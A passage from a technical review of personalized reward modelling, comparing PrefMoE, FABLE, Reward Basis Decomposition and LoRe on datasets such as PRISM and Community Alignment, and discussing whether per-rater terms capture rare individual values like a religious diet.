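Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, study the opposite danger to overfitting. They call it group preference collapse: a model trained on many users gives them the most popular preference even when it has information about their own. Their model answers questions about images and represents user u's preferences on topic f as

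z_uf = z̄_f + b_uf.

The prototype z̄_f is the average over users, and b_uf is a personal residual (Δ in the paper). Shared LoRA modules, one for each of the five topics (entertainment, fashion, lifestyle, shopping and travel), use these vectors to adjust the model's internal state. A router sets each module's weight for the current question.

Training pushes users with different preferences apart instead of shrinking the residuals. Each user's weight is proportional to (1 − ρ)^η, where ρ is the share of users with the same preference and η is at least zero. With η = 1, a person whose preference is unique among 50 users gets a weight of 0.98, while each member of a group of 25 with the same preference gets 0.5. The group still has a total weight of 12.5, so the weighting reduces but does not eliminate the advantage of larger groups. Training also adds artificial users who combine real users'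 preferences in new ways.

A further penalty discourages residuals from pointing along the prototype, in either direction, or resembling the same user's residuals on other topics. This keeps common tastes out of b_uf but also discourages some real deviations. For example, a user who is indifferent to a topic has b_uf = −z̄_f, which points exactly opposite to the prototype and so gets the largest penalty for alignment with it.

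The main test had 50 users, with an average of 135 training questions each about their preferences. Lyu and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.5-7B and added the components one at a time. In the table, collapse is the share of questions about items a user does not prefer in which the model wrongly accepts an item that is more popular than the one the user actually prefers.

| Components so far | Preference accuracy | Collapse |
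|---|---|---|
| Basic user embedding | 41.2% | 60.3% |
| Profile from photos and text | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| Residuals with extra weight on rare preferences | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Artificial users | 62.5% | 22.8% |
| Penalty on overlapping residuals | 64.7% | 14.6% |
| Router | 67.3% | 12.3% |

Weighting rare preferences improved accuracy by four points but hardly reduced collapse. The artificial users and the overlap penalty reduced it much more. Every model in the table has at least an embedding for each user, so the table doesn't measure what personalization adds overall.

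Accuracy rose from 28% with ordinary fine-tuning to 53% with the method for preferences held by at most four users, and from 50% to 73% for those held by nine or more. The method helped both groups by similar amounts, so the gap between them narrowed only from 22 points to 20.

PrefMoE's training requires annotations of which users share each preference, whereas reward learning has to infer this from choices. The observant rater's diet would have to fit under one of the five topics, probably lifestyle, where accuracy was lowest. The residual could then steer the lifestyle module toward rejecting certain foods. But all raters share that module, so if nobody else avoids those foods, it has to learn how to respond to them from this rater's own questions, about 27 of which are on lifestyle.

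### Learning only departures from a default

In all the models above, data determine the shared part, so the split between shared and individual values depends on the training method. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, fix the shared part in advance. Their method, FABLE, decides how an AI agent should handle each request: which memory to consult, which tool to use and what style of answer to give. The expected feedback on action a in situation c is

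s(c,a) + φ(c,a)ᵀb_u.

The default score s is the total from a set of hand-written rules minus the cost of the action. One rule adds 0.20 for asking for confirmation when the risk is high. The list φ has 254 features describing the action and how it suits the situation, and b_u (θ in the paper) is the user's departure from the default. Because s is frozen, fitting b_u cannot shift reward between the shared and individual parts. But FABLE fits each user independently, so if everyone dislikes a default rule, it has to fit a correction separately in each person's b_u.

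A normal prior regularizes b_u. Preferences a user states at the start count as extra observations with limited weight, so later behavior can override them. With one experiment's settings, a user who states a preference of +1 on a feature starts with an estimate of 0.5, and one later reaction that involves only that feature and points to −1 moves the estimate to −0.5. To choose an action, FABLE draws a random b_u from its current distribution and takes the best permitted action for that draw, so it tries uncertain options more often. Storing this distribution takes a 254 × 254 matrix per user, about 258 kilobytes at four bytes per entry.

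Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on simulated customer-service tasks with two artificial users, one who wanted concise answers and one who wanted more explanation. Each run had 20 learning tasks per domain, divided between the two users.

| Version | Match with preferred style | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default score only | 0.463 | 59.6% |
| b_u learned from feedback only | 0.553 | 58.3% |
| b_u from stated preferences, no later learning | 0.693 | 62.5% |
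| Both | 0.717 | 62.5% |

The individual term clearly helped with style, but most of the gain came from stated preferences. Adding learning from feedback contributed only 0.024 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.045). In a separate test on mathematics problems with one artificial user, the default alone matched the user's preferred style better than the full method did (0.784 against 0.711). The full method still scored higher after subtracting a penalty for each action (0.366 against 0.295), so it had apparently sacrificed some of the user's preferences to reduce those penalties.

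FABLE's features describe how the agent acts, not ingredients, so the observant rater's b_u cannot represent a dislike of pork. It could still capture that this person reacts better when the agent consults their stored profile, which might mention their religion. Avoiding pork this way depends on the language model using the profile sensibly.

Jin and colleagues prove exactly how permissions further limit what feedback can identify. Feedback can identify a combination of the entries of b_u only if that combination lies in the span of the features of permitted actions. If a user has disabled memory, no amount of feedback reveals which kind of memory they would have liked. As long as the prior treats the corresponding entries as independent of the others, FABLE's estimate of them and its uncertainty stay unchanged. This avoids false confidence, but only about preferences that have a feature.

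More features let b_u express more values but also require more feedback. In the paper's bound, the number of rounds needed for a given average loss grows with the cube of the number of features. Cutting 254 features to 50 lowers the requirement by a factor of about 131 if the dropped features don't matter. If dropping them adds half the allowed loss, the factor is 33. If it adds more than the allowed loss, the bound gives no guarantee at any number of rounds.

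Jin and colleagues propose choosing features by how much they are likely to affect the user's feedback. In the simplest case, a feature's score is its average squared value in likely situations multiplied by the expected square of the user's weight on it. Suppose observance were a feature with a weight of 2 that took the value 1 in one situation out of fifty and 0 in the rest. Its score would be 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. A feature with an average squared value of 1 and a weight of 0.3 would score 0.09 and rank higher. Developers can mark features that the method must keep, which would protect observance if the user mentioned it at the start.

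## Reward Basis Decomposition: a test on two large preference datasets

PALATE's six test raters and FABLE's two artificial users are too few to show whether individual terms help across a large population. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment, two public datasets of chatbot conversations that record who made each comparison. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), gives each rater u the weights w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is an average and δ_u is the rater's deviation from it within the subspace. The deviations made no measurable difference to predictions on either dataset.

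### What the datasets can reveal

PRISM's participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The number of comparisons per rater depends on how researchers turn these conversations into pairs. Bose and colleagues trained on about four per rater. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, extracted about 22 per rater from 1,232 people. Eldagla and colleagues used a version with 1,029 raters and a median of 15 held-out pairs per rater.

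Community Alignment has far more data per person. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Eldagla and colleagues kept the English conversations and the raters with at least 50 usable pairs, then sampled 200 of these raters to limit computation. The median sampled rater has 225 pairs, or about 75 separate choices if each choice among four responses yields three pairs. Keeping only English conversations probably removed most of the French, Italian and Brazilian raters and some of the cultural differences between raters.

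The two datasets also differ in what their responses contain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot about a loss. Some would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but we can't learn this from their choices if every candidate reply is secular. The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and sorted the replies by values from an international survey, in which "traditional" values include religious belief. When they drew four replies from a model at random, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four replies that represent diverse values.

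Community Alignment's candidate responses come from prompts that ask for diverse values, whereas PRISM's come from ordinary sampling. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found a matching difference through automated analysis of the pairs. PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment. Community Alignment is therefore the better place to look for individual values, and a null result there is more informative than one on PRISM.

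### Fitting the individual terms, then removing them

The features are the 4,096 numbers in the last-token state of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which stays frozen. The researchers call its original scoring layer the base reward model and use it as a baseline. RBD fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together by minimizing

average loss per comparison + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u ‖V δ_u‖².

The loss on a comparison is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalties apply to reward vectors and not directly to weights, so they don't depend on the arbitrary choice of columns in V.

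As in the mixed-effects models, the penalties determine how much of the reward counts as shared. For fixed reward vectors, the total penalty is lowest when V w̄ equals λ_δ/(λ_pop + λ_δ) times their average. The researchers tuned the penalties to λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, which makes this factor 0.999. The shared part is therefore almost exactly the mean, whereas the absolute penalties in earlier models favored the median. If 40% of raters put a weight of 1 on something and the rest are indifferent, the shared weight is about 0.4, while the median would be zero.

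The loss is averaged over comparisons and the penalty over raters, so doubling every rater's comparisons would not change either average much. The amount of shrinkage would stay the same, whereas with an ordinary normal prior it weakens as data accumulate. A badly chosen λ_δ could therefore hide real differences even between raters with hundreds of pairs.

To measure what the individual terms contribute, Eldagla and colleagues set every δ_u to zero after fitting and predicted the held-out choices again. If the terms contain real information about raters, accuracy should fall. The table gives results on Community Alignment, pooled over models with 5 to 20 shared directions and five random seeds.

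| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 64.0% |
| LoRe | 60.8% |
| RBD | 67.0% |

RBD's accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher than the base reward model's. The improvement came from a better shared reward, since removing the individual terms changed accuracy by only −0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19), or about six of the 9,010 test pairs.

LoRe scores low mostly because it overfits. It predicted 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of new ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for RBD. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without a penalty, which they describe as its most favorable setting, but tuned both of RBD's penalties on validation data. The six-point gap therefore reflects regularization and is not evidence that separating w̄ from δ_u improves predictions.

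The −0.07-point figure also includes models with a single shared direction (K = 1), which are a weak test. In these models, changing δ_u scales a rater's reward but doesn't change which response scores higher unless the total weight becomes negative, which happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits. Models with more directions can change the ranking in subtler ways, but they showed no benefit either.

An overly strong penalty doesn't seem to explain why the individual terms didn't help. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit at any of the nine values of λ_δ they tested, which ranged from 0 to 16. With no penalty, the individual terms contributed −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. This test included no values between 0 and 1, but the earlier tuning had also covered 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and validation accuracy differed by only about 0.1 points between settings. The terms also didn't help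 for the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

On PRISM, each rater's own fitted reward predicted that rater's choices about as well as the fitted reward of another rater chosen at random.

These averages are good at detecting differences that many raters share, but not rare ones. Suppose one of the 200 raters is religiously observant and one pair in ten involves religion. With about 45 held-out pairs per rater, four or five of this person's test pairs would involve religion. If the model got all of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.05 points, a quarter of the standard deviation.

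### Adapting to new raters

A low-rank model should be most useful for a new rater, because it has to estimate only K weights for that rater. Eldagla and colleagues fitted V and w̄ on 140 raters from Community Alignment, froze them, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60. The table shows the results over three seeds.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared reward only | With δ_u | Difference, in points |
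|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never improved the results. The decline at five comparisons is about as large as its standard deviation, so its exact size is uncertain. Well-tuned shrinkage can fall back on the shared reward, so it should do little harm on average. The penalty was therefore probably too weak for so little data. A stronger penalty would have brought the results closer to those of the shared reward, but there is no sign that it would have produced a gain.

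The shared reward transferred well to people whose data it had never seen, beating the base reward model by 2.9 points, almost the same margin as in the main test. A developer with fifty comparisons from each new user would have done best, among these options, by giving everyone the population average.

### Planting preferences to check the method

Eldagla and colleagues also tested RBD on data in which they knew that raters differed, because a null result could mean either that raters don't differ or that RBD can't detect the differences.

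Each of 60 synthetic personas had positive weights on some of ten concepts and negative weights on others. A language model wrote 1,200 responses covering both extremes of every concept, and all the personas judged pairs from this pool. If each persona had judged only responses written for it, a single reward could have scored well by detecting which persona a response was written for.

For 37% of distinct pairs, one persona preferred the first response and another preferred the second. On one split of the data, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, barely above chance, while rewards fitted to each persona predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a persona's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting its choices than another persona's reward, compared with a difference of about zero on the real datasets.

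However, RBD reached 89% with only one shared direction, so most of the disagreement among these personas must lie along a single line, with some at each end. The experiment shows that RBD can find a strong common division, but it is weaker evidence that RBD can find sixty different sets of values. Only about half of the fitted rewards resembled their own persona's true reward more than they resembled any other persona's.

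The researchers also planted an artificial preference in PRISM's real feature differences. They chose a direction r, removed any existing preference along it, and made one group of raters favor r and the other favor −r. With 15 pairs per rater, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. In the same test, personal rewards predicted 88% of choices, while a single reward for everyone predicted 57%. The results were similar whether r was random or represented a concept such as confidence or fluency. PRISM's few comparisons per rater are therefore enough to reveal some individual differences.

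But this difference is easy to find because all the raters disagree about the same thing. Every rater's comparisons help to locate r, whether that rater favors or opposes it, so a rater's own 15 pairs only have to show which side the rater is on. If nobody else holds or opposes a rater's value, the direction itself has to be found from those 15 pairs, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Eldagla and colleagues didn't test this case.

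The planted preference was also strong, with a size in each pair of half the length of a typical feature difference. If feature differences spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the length, which is 32 times smaller than the planted preference. The planted preference also affected every pair, whereas religion comes up in only a few. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that the features encode differently.

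### Correcting LoRe's accuracy

The null result is surprising because Bose and colleagues reported a gain. LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM for new raters with fewer than four training examples each, compared with 61.0% for a single reward fitted to everyone. Having 225 comparisons should improve accuracy by at least as much as having fewer than four.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released LoRe code, it scored about 98%, which is implausibly high for subjective choices. They traced this to a formatting fault. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with added brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the chosen response in every pair by the absence of these marks. Testing on held-out data didn't expose the fault, because the rejected responses there had the same marks.

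The fault also affected the shared directions, the columns of V. Because the marks were the same for every rater, all the columns converged on the one direction that detected them. When both responses were formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published numbers, but this doesn't explain why they had reported 71% rather than 98%. Rezk and colleagues also note that the released code doesn't reproduce the PRISM results because of errors in preparing the data.

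Eldagla and colleagues found and corrected another mistake in the code. LoRe has an optional penalty that pulls V toward the base model's reward vector, but the code loaded a column of weights from inside the network instead of that vector. The penalty was switched off in their main comparison.

LoRe requires each rater's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, so with one direction (K = 1) every rater has a weight of 1 and the model gives everyone the same reward. On the synthetic personas, LoRe scored 51% with one direction, while RBD, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. With two directions, LoRe also reached 89%, because one direction can be the negative of the other.

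In general, one extra column is enough to make up for the restriction, so K + 1 columns can replace K signed directions. For example, three columns pointing 120 degrees apart can reproduce any mixture of two signed directions if they are long enough. Signed weights therefore matter most when K is very small. They can't explain RBD's advantage on Community Alignment, where RBD did just as well when every rater had the same weights.

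### The raters this test cannot detect

The experiment's main limit is that Vδ_u always lies in the shared subspace. The observant rater from the recipe example has the same projection onto that subspace as the average rater, so the correct δ_u is zero and RBD would detect nothing individual about this person.

The null result is therefore only indirect evidence about residuals, though it does make some kinds look less promising. Estimating δ_u is easier than estimating a dense residual on 4,096 features, because δ_u has at most 20 numbers per rater and its directions are learned from everyone's data. If about 135 training pairs per rater are too few to find useful differences in δ_u, they are probably too few for the dense residual. RBD's V could also have included a direction for a value that divided a sizeable part of the pool. RBD gained nothing from this flexibility, which suggests that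 such divisions are either rare in these data or hard to detect in these features.

The results that Eldagla and colleagues found don't rule out a few strong, isolated values. Raters could agree closely about accuracy, tone and formatting, yet have separate commitments that come up in one conversation out of fifty, and the results would be exactly the same. To tell whether raters had such commitments, Eldagla and colleagues would have had to fit b_u as well and examine the few pairs to which it applied.

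The features may be part of the problem. They come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' experiments with synthetic raters suggest that such features can miss how people differ.

Even with suitable features, the size of a fitted residual could be misleading. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 raters from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a shared reward vector to each. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). Yet each predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own vector did, and their scores for the same pairs correlated at 0.92. Feature differences apparently vary little in most of the 4,096 dimensions, so two vectors can differ there without affecting predictions. A long b_u could likewise consist of differences that never change a predicted choice.

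Naming a personal value is also difficult. One method is to have a language model write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, then use the average feature difference as that concept's direction. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts with two language models. The two directions for creativity nearly matched (cosine 0.95), but those for repetition were partly opposed (cosine −0.25). A developer who searched residuals for religious observance might therefore get different results depending on which model wrote the examples.

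### Other evidence on individual terms

Rezk and colleagues compared several personalized reward models on three datasets, training them all on the same small language models. One dataset, TLDR, contains summaries of Reddit posts, and each rater prefers one of two styles. Another, Pref-LaMP, tests whether a model can tell the title a researcher gave a paper from the title of a similar paper. The table shows held-out accuracy for new raters, in percent.

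| | TLDR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per new rater | 100 | 14.5 | 49.2 |
| One reward for everyone | 73.7 | 64.5 | 85.0 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 56.5 | 65.6 |
| PAL | 87.0 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues' method | 65.3 | 62.7 | 51.5 |
| Separate networks | 76.8 | 49.7 | 65.3 |

On PRISM, no personalized model beat the single reward. The paper's main text reports a wider gap, 77.9% for the single reward against at most 74.3% for the personalized models, but those figures use only one test pair per rater. The result also depends on how the single reward is computed, since a second version that averages scores over all the words in a response reached 59.2%, below several of the personalized models.

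TLDR is the exception, and it resembles the planted PRISM experiment. Its raters fall into two groups that differ in style, and each of the ten training raters gave about 2,100 comparisons. LoRe and PAL need only two shared directions to represent the groups, and they beat the single reward by 9 and 13 points. Low-rank personalization can work when people differ along a common direction and provide enough data.

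Rezk and colleagues also found that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward steers a language model's writing. On Pref-LaMP, LoRe's accuracy was 19 points below the single reward's, but with a 7-billion-parameter model, the titles produced using the two rewards overlapped equally well with the researchers' real ones. Showing the language model relevant examples of a person's past choices, without a reward model, worked better than either. Such examples also show what titles in the person's field look like, so individual taste may account for only part of the improvement. Still, a person's data can evidently be useful even when they don't improve a reward model.

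Kang wrote partly to explain this mixed record. Efficient low-rank learning requires diverse raters. They are guaranteed to be diverse enough if the K × K matrix (1/N) Σ_u w_u w_uᵀ has full rank, which means that every mixture of the shared directions matters to at least one rater. If all raters had the same weights w̄, this matrix would be w̄w̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so the guarantee would fail for any K above 1. The raters that RBD fitted on Community Alignment come close to this case. Efficient learning may still be possible there, because full rank is sufficient but not necessary.

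A single unusual rater can give the matrix full rank, but the guarantee is then very weak. Kang's bound on the number of comparisons grows with 1/γ², where γ is the smallest increase in average loss caused by an error that leads to a wrong recommendation. If only one rater in 1,000 cares about a direction, an error there raises the average loss about a thousand times less than if everyone did, so the bound is about a million times larger. The true requirement is probably much lower, but full rank still gives a lone dissenter little practical assurance. The theory also leaves out residuals.

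Movva and colleagues did find individual differences on Community Alignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to describe how two responses differ with 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model then named the features. For each feature, the researchers assumed that raters' coefficients follow a normal distribution and estimated its standard deviation. The most divisive feature by far was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

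To test whether adjusting for individual raters improved prediction, the researchers fitted a shared model to the less active half of the raters. For each of the others, they then adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs, shrinking it toward the shared value. After 16 conversations, the area under the ROC curve was up to 1.1% higher, a small but statistically significant gain. With fewer conversations, choosing those whose responses differed most on this feature produced larger gains than choosing at random.

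It is unclear why RBD showed no such gain in the same dataset. Movva and colleagues estimated one number per rater, for a feature they already knew was divisive, while RBD had to learn its directions and several weights per rater. Their measure can also improve when the probabilities are better ordered, even if the predicted winners stay the same.

The personal term resembles a residual with one nonzero entry, which belongs to the same feature for every rater. All the b_u are multiples of a single vector, so a low-rank model with K = 2 could represent everyone exactly. The result supports giving people their own weights on a shared direction, but it doesn't show that anyone has a value outside the shared subspace.

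Movva and colleagues also give an example of how a fitted weight can misrepresent what people value. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A personal weight could mislead in the same way, since someone who rejects religious remarks in answers about travel may still want recipes that respect their religious diet.
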